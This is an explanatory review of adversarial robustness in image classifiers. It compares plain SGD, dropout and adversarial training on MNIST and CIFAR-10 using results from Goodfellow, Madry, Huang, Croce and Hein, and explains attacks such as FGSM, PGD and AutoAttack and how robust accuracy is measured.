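# Adversarial training, dropout and plain SGD: classification accuracy on perturbed inputs

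## The three training methods and how accuracy on perturbed inputs is measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Neural networks do this well on pictures from the same source as their training data, but badly on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. On photographs, the alteration can be too small for a person to see.

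Networks trained with plain SGD lose most of their accuracy on perturbed inputs, and so do networks trained with dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting. Networks trained on perturbed inputs, a method called adversarial training, keep much more of their accuracy. How much more depends on the size of the perturbation and the strength of the attack that produced it.

### Three objectives and one optimiser

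A network's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, written θ. For an image x with correct label y, the loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss step by step. Each step takes a small random batch of training images, computes the direction in which changing θ lowers the batch's loss fastest, and moves θ slightly in that direction.

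Plain SGD training minimises the average loss on the training images as they are:

E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where E stands for the average over pairs of image and label.

Dropout adds random damage to the network while it trains. In the procedure of Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, every presentation of a training image comes with a fresh random mask r. The mask keeps each unit with probability p and sets it to zero otherwise. The quantity to minimise is the same loss, averaged over masks as well as over images:

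E[ L(θ, x, y; r) ], with the average over x, y and r

Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to drop about 20% of the input units and half of the hidden ones. At test time they used every unit and multiplied its outgoing weights by p, the probability of keeping that unit during training, so that the next layer received the same input on average as it had in training. They designed dropout to prevent overfitting, and its objective has no term for perturbed images. On handwritten digits, a dropout network had a test error of 1.35%, compared with about 1.60% for the best earlier comparable networks, which ignored the layout of the pixels and used neither dropout nor pretraining.

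Adversarial training replaces the loss at each image by the worst loss nearby. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ in S

Here δ is a change to the image and S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε. The label stays y. Finding the maximum means attacking the current network, and training lowers the average of these maxima. In practice, the program computes perturbations for each batch against the current θ, holds them fixed, and takes an ordinary SGD step on the perturbed images. A theorem by Danskin justifies this step when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for modern networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the worst-case loss fall steadily.

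Some versions keep clean images in the mixture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave half the weight to the clean image and half to its perturbed counterpart x′:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x′, y)

They tried no other split, because their first guess worked well enough.

All three methods use SGD as the optimiser. Srivastava and colleagues used it to train dropout networks in the same way as standard networks, except for the masks, and Mądry and colleagues applied it to perturbed images. "Plain SGD" therefore means SGD with nothing added. A comparison of adversarial training with plain SGD varies the loss while keeping the optimiser fixed.

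The formulas for dropout and adversarial training look alike because both methods disturb the computation during training, but dropout takes an average over random disturbances, while adversarial training takes a maximum over chosen ones. This difference doesn't depend on whether a method disturbs units or pixels, since dropping units can also be a worst-case method. Srivastava and colleagues mention earlier work, by Globerson and Roweis and by Dekel and colleagues, in which an adversary picked which units to drop, up to a fixed number, though that work covered only models without hidden units.

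### Two data sets and two ways to measure a change

Most of the experiments use MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. CIFAR-10, distributed by Krizhevsky, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. A classifier receives an MNIST image as 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072, because each colour pixel has three values. The files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1.

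A norm measures the size of a change to an input's values as a single number. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change that an experiment allows, measured in its chosen norm.

The same ε allows much larger changes in the l-infinity norm than in the l2 norm. If all n values of an image change by exactly ε, the change has an l2 length of ε√n. For MNIST √n is 28, so a change of 0.25 to every pixel has an l2 length of 7.0. An l2 length of 1.5 spread evenly over an MNIST image changes each pixel by only 1.5/28, or about 0.054. For CIFAR-10 √n is about 55.4, so a perturbation with the common l-infinity size of 8/255 (eight grey levels, about 0.031) has an l2 length of up to 1.74.

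| Data set | Stated size | Same change in the other norm, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity 0.1 | l2 2.8 |
| MNIST | l-infinity 0.25 | l2 7.0 |
| MNIST | l-infinity 0.3 | l2 8.4 |
| MNIST | l2 1.5 | 0.054 per pixel |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 8/255 | l2 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 0.5 | 0.009 per value, or 2.3/255 |

These conversions hold before clipping. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so attacks set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Clipping matters on MNIST because most pixels are already close to pure black or pure white, and pushing them further in the same direction has little or no effect. If half of the pixels lost their step this way, the l2 length of the 0.25 change would fall from 7.0 to about 5.

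An l2 perturbation also doesn't have to be spread evenly across the image. On MNIST, an l2 limit of 1.5 allows two pixels to change from black to white, which an l-infinity limit of 0.054 forbids. On CIFAR-10, an l2 limit of 0.5 allows a single colour value to change by half its range, while an l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values to change at once, for a total l2 length more than three times the 0.5 limit. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, and a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

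Perturbation sizes also depend on how the images are scaled. Mądry and colleagues use a size of 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 result at ε = 0.1, but they had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 is not directly comparable with 8/255. Their well-known ImageNet picture uses ε = 0.007, which is one grey level on that network's scale, whereas one grey level on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.004.

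### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the vulnerability using a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Let the score be w·x + b, where a positive score means "seven" and a negative score means "three". Suppose the image has 784 pixels, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1.

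The attacker lowers the score most by shifting every pixel by the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight. Each shift lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so shifting all 784 pixels lowers it by 3.92.

If the direction of each pixel's change is instead random, with both directions equally likely, the perturbation has the same l-infinity size (0.1) and l2 length (2.8), but the contributions of +0.005 and −0.005 mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The deliberately chosen directions produce a sum 28 times as large as a typical random one.

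If the classifier uses the logistic function to turn its score into a probability, an image with a score of 2 has a probability of 0.88 of being a seven. The random change leaves the probability between about 0.87 and 0.89 in most cases. The chosen change lowers the score to −1.92 and the probability to 0.13. The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. Getting 592 of the 784 right lowers the score by 2, which puts the image on the boundary between the classes, so an attacker with only rough knowledge of the weights can still succeed.

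With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the worst-case shift is εmn. It grows in proportion to n even though the perturbation's l-infinity size stays at ε, whereas the random shift grows only with √n. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that training on random noise is a very inefficient defence, because noise with mean zero does not change the score on average. Dropout on the inputs of this model would also add only random variation around the expected score.

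The linear case also shows what the maximum in the adversarial objective does. For a label y of +1 or −1, the loss of logistic regression is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score. The worst case within ε replaces ys by ys − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the magnitudes of the weights. Here that sum is 39.2 and the penalty is 3.92. An image resists every allowed change only if its score lies more than 3.92 on the correct side. (The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues print also multiplies the penalty by y, which is right only for the positive class.)

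Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on real digits. They used a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. This is good evidence that a linear model can fail without any unusual flaw. They supported the further claim that deep networks fail for the same reason indirectly, by showing that an attack that treats a deep network as if it were linear works on many of them.

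### From the linear case to a standard set of attacks

That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It needs one backward pass, about as much work as one step of training. For logistic regression, the result is the true worst case. For a deep network, it is an approximation based on the slope at the starting point, and it gets worse as ε grows and the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed region after each one.

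FGSM and PGD use a network's gradient to perturb images. In a white-box attack, the attacker has complete knowledge of the tested network and uses its gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbed images on another network and then applies them to the tested one. Transfer attacks work because different networks often make the same mistakes, but they usually reduce accuracy less than white-box attacks.

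Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack of a specified size. Early papers often report error rates on perturbed images instead, and subtracting these from 100% gives the robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy would ideally be the share of images for which no allowed change causes an error. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that computing this figure exactly is intractable in general. A failed attack does not prove that an image is safe, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Certification methods prove lower bounds, which are often far too low. The two bounds are occasionally close. For an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues at an l-infinity size of 0.3, the proven lower bound is 93.32%, and the best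 attack in a large comparison left accuracy at 93.96%.

That comparison comes from Croce and Hein (2020), *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack to make the upper bound harder to inflate. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and maximize different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack searches randomly without gradients, using 5,000 queries to the network. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

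AutoAttack uses varied attacks because of gradient masking, where a network looks robust only because its gradients keep an attack from finding errors that exist within the allowed region. Croce and Hein show that when a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that it rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This happened with a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing its raw class scores by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any of the network's decisions. The network kept 79.67% accuracy under the PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under all of AutoAttack. In the most extreme case, a network by Pang and colleagues scored 89.48% under one PGD variant and 0.00% under the other.

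Such failures were common in published work. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, and 48 of them had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

### What a robust accuracy has to state

Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against many attacks, always at an l-infinity size of 8/255. Some of their results show how much the measured accuracy can change when only the attack changes.

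| Attack | Network used to compute it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The tested network | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The tested network | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The tested network | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

The network classifies fewer than half of the images correctly under a twenty-step white-box attack, although it looks almost unaffected by perturbations if you read only the bottom row. Croce and Hein later measured 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 network from the same group.

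The size of the perturbation, ε, matters at least as much. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues that had a clean accuracy of 92.82%. Under l-infinity perturbations, its accuracy fell to 42.55% at ε = 4/255 and 6.36% at ε = 8/255, so it could seem moderately robust or nearly defenceless depending on which ε was tested.

Croce and Hein also tested two CIFAR-10 networks by Engstrom and colleagues, each trained against the type of perturbation used to test it. One had 49.25% accuracy under l-infinity perturbations of size 8/255, and the other had 69.24% under l2 perturbations of size 0.5. The higher accuracy doesn't mean the l2 network is more robust, because the two tests allowed different perturbations.

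Arithmetic alone can rule out some claims of robustness. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of l-infinity size 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier that gives one fixed answer to that image can be right for at most one class, so its true robust accuracy is at most about 10% on a test set with ten equally sized classes. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a size of 0.7. They had tested only with FGSM, which did not find the grey image.

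RobustBench, a public leaderboard, fixes these choices in advance. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack throughout, limit CIFAR-10 perturbations to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm, and also list any outside attack that does more damage. They chose these limits so that no perturbation within them should change an image's correct label. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but objects that it covers only networks built for robustness, with no ordinary ones for comparison. Figures for plain SGD and dropout have to come from separate experiments, each with its own norm, perturbation size and attack.

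## The 2014 MNIST experiment on a dropout network with and without adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues tested maxout networks, which are designed for use with dropout, on MNIST in the paper that introduced FGSM. Under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced the error rate on perturbed test digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found the examples with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that was slow because it needs many steps for each image. They therefore kept a pool of adversarial examples, replaced a random part of it from time to time, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training set. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units trained this way had an error below 1.2% on unperturbed images. A network of the same size had an error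 of 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout. They saw an improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, and they gave no error rate for the adversarially trained network on perturbed images.

FGSM greatly reduced the computation needed for adversarial training, so Goodfellow and colleagues could compute new examples against the current network throughout training. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) estimate in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* that using FGSM roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

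### The maxout network and its training

An ordinary unit computes one weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest:

h(x) = max(w₁·x + b₁, …, wₖ·x + bₖ)

A maxout unit that takes the maximum of two sums, z and −z, computes the absolute value of z. With more sums, it can approximate any convex curve with straight pieces, so the network learns the shape of its activation functions as well as the weights. Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues designed the unit to work well with dropout in *Maxout Networks* (2013). Their MNIST network had two maxout layers and a softmax layer, which turns ten class scores into probabilities. According to *Piecewise Linear Multilayer Perceptrons and Dropout* (Goodfellow, 2013), each maxout layer computed 1,200 weighted sums and took the maximum over groups of five, which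 gave it 240 units.

As long as the same sum stays largest in every unit, the class scores are a linear function of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and found that its class scores followed visibly straight segments. An attack that assumes linearity should therefore work well on this network.

Adversarial training gave equal weight to the clean and FGSM losses, with ε = 0.25. The paper justified this size by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, either ink or no ink. A change of 0.25 leaves a black pixel darker than mid-grey and a white one lighter, and people can read such images easily.

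The network with 240 units per layer improved on clean images but still misclassified some of the perturbed training images, so Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged each layer to 1,600 units. A network needs enough units to output the same class everywhere near one training image and a different class near another. A linear classifier can't do this, because its score changes at the same rate everywhere.

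They also changed the rule for when to stop training. The original procedure held back 10,000 training images as a validation set and stopped once the validation error had not fallen for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). With adversarial training, the error on clean validation images levelled off while the error on perturbed ones was still changing. They used the perturbed images to choose the number of epochs, then retrained on all 60,000 training images.

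### Results on clean and perturbed digits

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give adversarial training two possible aims, which are robustness to attack and a lower error on clean images. The 2014 experiment measured both. The clean errors were:

| Units per layer | Adversarial training | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | No | 0.94% |
| 240 | Yes | 0.84% |
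| 1,600 | No | 1.14% |
| 1,600 | Yes | 0.782% (average of five runs) |

Four of the five runs had an error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. On 10,000 test images, the drop from 0.94% to 0.84% is ten images, about equal to the chance variation in a count of 94 errors. The gap between the two larger networks, about 36 images, is harder to explain by chance, although their stopping rules may also have differed. Goodfellow and colleagues called 0.782% statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier network that combined pretraining with dropout.

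The low clean error may not have required the larger layers. Lyu and colleagues trained the original maxout network on perturbations with an l2 length of 1 and reached a clean error of 0.78%. The improvement in clean accuracy is unusual, since adversarial training lowers it in most later experiments on photographs.

The effect on perturbed images was far larger. Goodfellow and colleagues computed FGSM examples on each network and tested them on both:

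| Network used to compute the examples | Error without adversarial training | Error with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| With adversarial training | 40.9% | 17.9% |

Accuracy under the white-box attack was 10.6% without adversarial training, about what guessing among ten digits would give, and 82.1% with it. The adversarially trained network still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%, compared with 97.6% for the network without adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues do not state how many units the latter network had, so a difference in size could account for some of the gap in accuracy.

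In the last column of the table, the examples computed on the other network caused more errors (19.6%) than the white-box examples (17.9%), although transfer attacks usually do less damage. The difference is about 170 images, which is more than chance would usually produce. White-box FGSM therefore missed some errors within the allowed region, and the network's true robust accuracy at this perturbation size was at most 80.4%.

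FGSM can miss errors because the loss surface may curve before its single step ends. Training on FGSM examples can lower the training loss either by making the network resistant or by curving the loss surface so that the single step goes in the wrong direction, and an FGSM test can't distinguish the two. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) makes the same objection to single-step tests in general, because a less linear network can do well on them and still fail against a multi-step attack. In later experiments, multi-step attacks did succeed against networks trained on single-step examples. The 17.9% is best read as the error under the same attack, at the same size, that the network had trained on.

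### Dropout in the baseline

Goodfellow and colleagues call the network with the 89.4% error "a maxout network" and never explicitly say that they trained it with dropout, but there is strong indirect evidence that they did. They later describe it as the same kind of model as the adversarially trained network, which used dropout. Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues report that the original maxout network, which had a clean error of 0.94%, also used dropout. Lyu and colleagues list both the 0.94% and the 0.84% results under "Maxout + dropout".

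The experiment compares dropout alone with dropout plus adversarial training. It does not include a maxout network trained with plain SGD and neither method. The fall in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% therefore measures what adversarial training adds to a dropout network, but not what dropout adds to plain SGD or how well adversarial training works without dropout.

### Why random noise did not help

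Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the training images would have made the network more robust. As controls, they trained one maxout network on images with each pixel randomly shifted up or down by 0.25, and another on images with each pixel shifted by a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25. Their error rates on FGSM examples were 86.2% and 90.4% respectively, close to that of the network trained without noise.

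The first control is more informative because its noise, before clipping, had the same l-infinity size (0.25) and l2 length (7.0) as an FGSM perturbation and differed only in direction. The second control used weaker noise, with a typical l2 length of about 4.0.

In the linear example with 784 pixels, a typical random change moved the score only 1/28 as much as the worst-case change. A noisy image is therefore about as easy to classify as a clean one. Goodfellow and colleagues add that noise often lowers the loss, because a random change is as likely to help the correct class as to hurt it.

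Measurements on a similar network support this explanation. Lyu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every pixel. This noise has a typical l2 length of 8.4, longer than the FGSM perturbation, but it raised the error of a maxout network with dropout only from 0.94% to 2.42%. A network that already classifies almost all noisy images correctly has little to learn from them. Adversarial training selects the rare directions in which the network fails, and Goodfellow and colleagues compare it to searching noisy images for the hard ones.

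### The penalty inside the loss

For logistic regression, the effect of training on the worst direction has an exact formula. A change δ to the image adds y(w·δ) to ys, the score times the label. Pixel i lowers this sum most, by ε|wᵢ|, when δᵢ = −εy·sign(wᵢ). Over all the pixels the reduction is ε‖w‖₁, as in the linear example, so the worst-case loss is

log(1 + e^(−(ys − ε‖w‖₁)))

An l1 penalty, a common form of weight decay, contains the same norm but puts it outside the logarithm:

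log(1 + e^(−ys)) + λ‖w‖₁

The penalty's position matters because the logarithm flattens out for images that the classifier gets right by a wide margin. In the earlier example, ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖₁ = 39.2. If λ is also 0.1, the penalty is 3.92 in both formulas. The l1 penalty adds 3.92 to the loss for any image. The attack adds 1.93 when ys = 2, raising the loss from 0.13 to 2.06, but only 0.002 when ys = 10.

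Lowering ys by some amount never raises the loss by more than that amount, so an l1 penalty with λ = ε always adds at least as much to the loss as the worst attack could. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that weight decay overestimates the damage, and that the overestimate grows with several classes or hidden layers. In their one test on a maxout network, they applied an l1 coefficient of 0.0025 to the first layer, a hundredth of the ε they used, and the network still had more than 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but did not improve clean accuracy. They report no FGSM error for any of these networks, so the test doesn't show whether weight decay makes a deep network more robust.

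Galloway and colleagues reran the logistic regression on threes and sevens and disputed part of this account. With FGSM training at ε = 0.25, the classifier had an error of about 4% on clean images and 29% on FGSM examples, compared with 1.6% and 99% in the original experiment. An l1 penalty alone cut the FGSM error to 43% at about the same clean error, and a much stronger one cut it to 25%. They also found that the penalty inside the loss did not fade during training, although Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested it might. At ε = 0.25, the penalty was so large that it kept most images on the steep part of the loss, where it acts much like an ordinary l1 penalty.

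These results weaken the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbations. But the resistance did not extend to every attack. Galloway and colleagues reduced the FGSM-trained classifier's accuracy to chance by completely changing about 20 well-chosen pixels, an attack that the ordinary classifier withstood.

The formula carries over to deep networks only approximately. Lyu and colleagues replaced the loss near each image by a straight-line approximation, which turns the loss at the FGSM example into

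L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. With the half-and-half weighting of 2014, the penalty is half as large. Adversarial training then amounts to penalising a steep loss around each training image. For logistic regression, ‖∇ₓL‖₁ equals ‖w‖₁ times the probability of the wrong class, which again is close to zero for confident, correct answers. The approximation holds only if the loss stays nearly straight over the whole step, which is doubtful for a step as large as 0.25.

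### The evidence on model averaging, pretraining and dropout

Goodfellow and colleagues claim in their introduction that dropout, pretraining and model averaging do not significantly reduce a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, but the evidence differs a great deal across the three methods.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested model averaging with an ensemble of twelve maxout networks trained from different random seeds. The ensemble's error was 91.1% on FGSM examples aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples aimed at just one member. A single network's error was 89.4%, so averaging gave almost no protection at this perturbation size.

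Goodfellow and colleagues report no direct test of pretraining. The nearest result is for a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that learns to predict any part of an image and its label from the rest. It had a clean error of 0.88% and an FGSM error of 97.5% at ε = 0.25. However, *Joint Training of Deep Boltzmann Machines for Classification* (Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio, 2013) had developed this model to avoid pretraining one layer at a time. Later in their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues use the 97.5% error to show that generative training is not enough for robustness.

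An earlier experiment by Szegedy and colleagues comes closer to testing pretraining. They trained an autoencoder layer without labels, then kept it fixed and put a classifier on top. Fooling this network on every training image took an average change of 0.086 per pixel, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two ordinary networks. This suggests a modest benefit, although the networks also differed in their number of layers and units.

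The 89.4% error rate shows that a dropout network can fail almost completely, but measuring how much dropout reduces vulnerability would require testing the same network without dropout. The other models in the paper can't replace that comparison, because the type of model makes a large difference. At ε = 0.25, the FGSM error was 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 55.4% for a shallow network of radial basis function units, which respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The maxout network's error lies between the two, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of dropout from that of the maxout design.

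## The 2015 three-way comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) made the comparison missing from the 2014 experiment. In *Learning With Adversary*, they trained networks with plain SGD, dropout and two forms of adversarial training, and tested them all against the same attacks. Under the strongest attack on MNIST, accuracy was 7.4% for a plain SGD network with two hidden layers, 19.3% for a dropout network, and 83.6% and 86.2% for the two adversarially trained networks. The order was the same on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training. Adding it brought plain SGD almost level with adversarial training.

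The paper went through six versions between 10 November 2015 and 16 January 2016, and its title changed to *Learning with a Strong Adversary*. Figures quoted from different versions may differ.

### A worst case inside the training loss

Huang and colleagues train the network to minimise the highest loss among images close to each training image. Mądry and colleagues used the same min-max objective in 2017 with a stronger attack. This objective has no term for the clean image, whereas the loss used by Goodfellow and colleagues gives the clean and perturbed images equal weight.

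Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Huang's group replaced the loss near each image with a straight-line approximation. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a small change r raises the loss by about g·r. Under an l2 limit of ε, the change that raises this product most points along the gradient:

r = ε g/‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₂

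Under an l-infinity limit, the same reasoning gives ε·sign(g), which is FGSM.

Each training step perturbs a batch in this way against the current network, then takes an ordinary SGD step on the perturbed images. The paper calls this method LWA, for "learning with an adversary".

For logistic regression, the worst-case change of l2 length ε lowers ys, the score times the label, by exactly ε‖w‖₂. In the earlier linear example with 784 weights of ±0.05, ‖w‖₂ is 1.4, so the worst-case change of length 1.5 lowers the score by 2.1. This moves an image with a score of 2 just across the boundary, to −0.1.

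Huang and colleagues also proved that this worst-case loss can keep the weights from growing without limit. When a straight boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, ordinary logistic regression has no best solution, because doubling all the weights always lowers the loss. If the gap between the classes is narrower than 2ε, the attacker can move images from both sides until they overlap. Every straight boundary then has at least one perturbed image on it or on the wrong side, so larger weights can no longer push the total loss towards zero. If the gap is wider than 2ε, the guarantee no longer holds, which is why Huang and colleagues call the method a weaker form of regularisation than an explicit penalty on the weights.

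### Three single-step attacks

The three attacks each take one step based on a linear approximation. They differ in which quantity they approximate and how they spread the change over the pixels.

Adv_Alpha uses the network's class outputs, which the paper writes as α. It computes the gradient of every output to estimate how quickly changing the image can close the gap between the correct class and each wrong one, then moves the image towards the class that seems to need the shortest step. For example, the correct output for an image of a 4 might lead the output for 7 by 0.6 and the output for 9 by 0.8. If the best direction towards 7 closes the gap by 0.3 per unit of l2 length and the best direction towards 9 closes it by 0.8, the 7 needs a step of length 2 and the 9 a step of length 1. The attack therefore moves towards the 9, even though the 7 has the second-highest output.

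Adv_Loss uses only the gradient of the loss and takes the l2 step given above. With cross-entropy, this gradient combines the directions towards all the wrong classes and gives more weight to those the network assigns higher probability. In the example, it would lean towards the 7 and could miss the shorter route. But Adv_Alpha needs K times as much gradient computation for K classes, so Huang and colleagues used only loss-based perturbations in training.

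Adv_Loss_Sign takes the same step as FGSM, but the paper gives the step's size as an l2 length. On MNIST, an l2 length of 1.5 changes each pixel by about 0.054, roughly a fifth of the 0.25 used in 2014.

A sign step uses a fixed l2 length inefficiently because it changes pixels that hardly affect the loss as much as pixels that affect it a lot. In an image where 100 pixels have a gradient of 1 and the other 684 have gradients close to zero, an l2 length of 1.5 lets Adv_Loss change each of the 100 pixels by 0.15, which raises the loss by about 15 in the straight-line approximation. With the same length, Adv_Loss_Sign changes all 784 pixels by 0.054 and raises the loss by about 5.4. The two methods raise the loss equally only when every pixel has a gradient of the same magnitude, as in the linear example.

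### Accuracy as the perturbation grows

To compare the attacks, Huang and colleagues trained a LeNet, a small convolutional network, in the normal way and plotted its accuracy on MNIST against perturbations of l2 size 0 to 4. The network correctly classified all its training images and 99.1% of the held-out ones. Its accuracy fell under every attack as the perturbation grew. Adv_Alpha reduced accuracy slightly more than Adv_Loss across the range, and both reduced it far more than Adv_Loss_Sign. At size 1.5, the normally trained LeNet in their results table had 50.1% accuracy under Adv_Alpha, 51.9% under Adv_Loss and 80.8% under Adv_Loss_Sign.

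The largest perturbation on these curves has an l2 length of 4, which would change each pixel by 0.143 if spread evenly. This is smaller than the perturbation in the 2014 experiment, where the FGSM step of 0.25 per pixel has an l2 length of 7.0 before clipping.

Another set of curves compares LeNets trained by the different methods. Their accuracies on clean images all lie between 99.1% and 99.4%, but under Adv_Alpha with perturbations of size 1.5, they range from 48.9% to 96.3%.

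### Results on MNIST

The simplest networks had two hidden layers. All the perturbations in this table have an l2 size of 1.5.

| Training method | Hidden units | Clean | Fixed set | Adv_Loss_Sign | Adv_Loss | Adv_Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (plain SGD) | 100, 100 | 97.7% | 36.1% | 28.7% | 20.1% | 7.4% |
| Dropout | 200, 200 | 98.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% | 32.1% | 19.3% |
| Goodfellow's method | 500, 500 | 99.1% | 97.2% | 93.9% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
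| LWA | 500, 500 | 99.0% | 97.4% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| LWA on a hidden layer | 200, 500 | 98.6% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 67.3% | 64.6% |

For the last three columns, Huang and colleagues computed new perturbations on each tested network, so these are white-box attacks. For the fixed set, they perturbed the images once, using Adv_Loss on the normal network, and tested every network on those same images. The fixed set is a transfer attack on the dropout and adversarially trained networks.

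The normal network's score on the fixed set should match its score in the other column, because both report the same attack, Adv_Loss on the normal network. But one score is 36.1% and the other is 20.1%. The normal LeNet and the normal CIFAR-10 network show the same mismatch, which the description of the tests doesn't explain. Perhaps the fixed images came from a separately trained normal network, in which case the fixed-set column shows a transfer attack on every network in the table.

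A more serious problem is that the networks differed in size. Leaving out bias terms, the plain SGD network had about 89,000 weights, the dropout network about 199,000 and the networks with 500 units per layer about 647,000. The 12-point difference between dropout and plain SGD therefore combines the effect of dropout with that of a network more than twice as large. The much larger lead of adversarial training also includes an effect of size, since its networks had about seven times as many weights as the plain SGD network.

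The LeNet results don't have this problem because all the methods used the same type of network. The perturbations again had an l2 size of 1.5.

| Training method | Clean | Fixed set | Adv_Loss_Sign | Adv_Loss | Adv_Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (plain SGD) | 99.1% | 74.6% | 80.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Dropout | 99.2% | 72.2% | 76.9% | 53.2% | 48.9% |
| Goodfellow's method with dropout | 99.4% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 90.7% | 90.4% |
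| LWA with dropout | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 96.3% | 96.3% |

Adversarial training kept a lead of at least 40 points over both baselines under Adv_Alpha, so the unequal layers can't have produced most of its advantage. Dropout lost its lead over plain SGD. It was 1.2 points worse under Adv_Alpha, 1.3 points better under Adv_Loss, and worse on the other two sets. These figures are no evidence that dropout protected LeNet at all.

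Both adversarially trained LeNets also used dropout, so the rise from 48.9% to 90.4% or 96.3% measures what adversarial training adds to dropout, as in the 2014 maxout experiment. But in the two-layer comparison, the paper lists dropout only for the dropout network.

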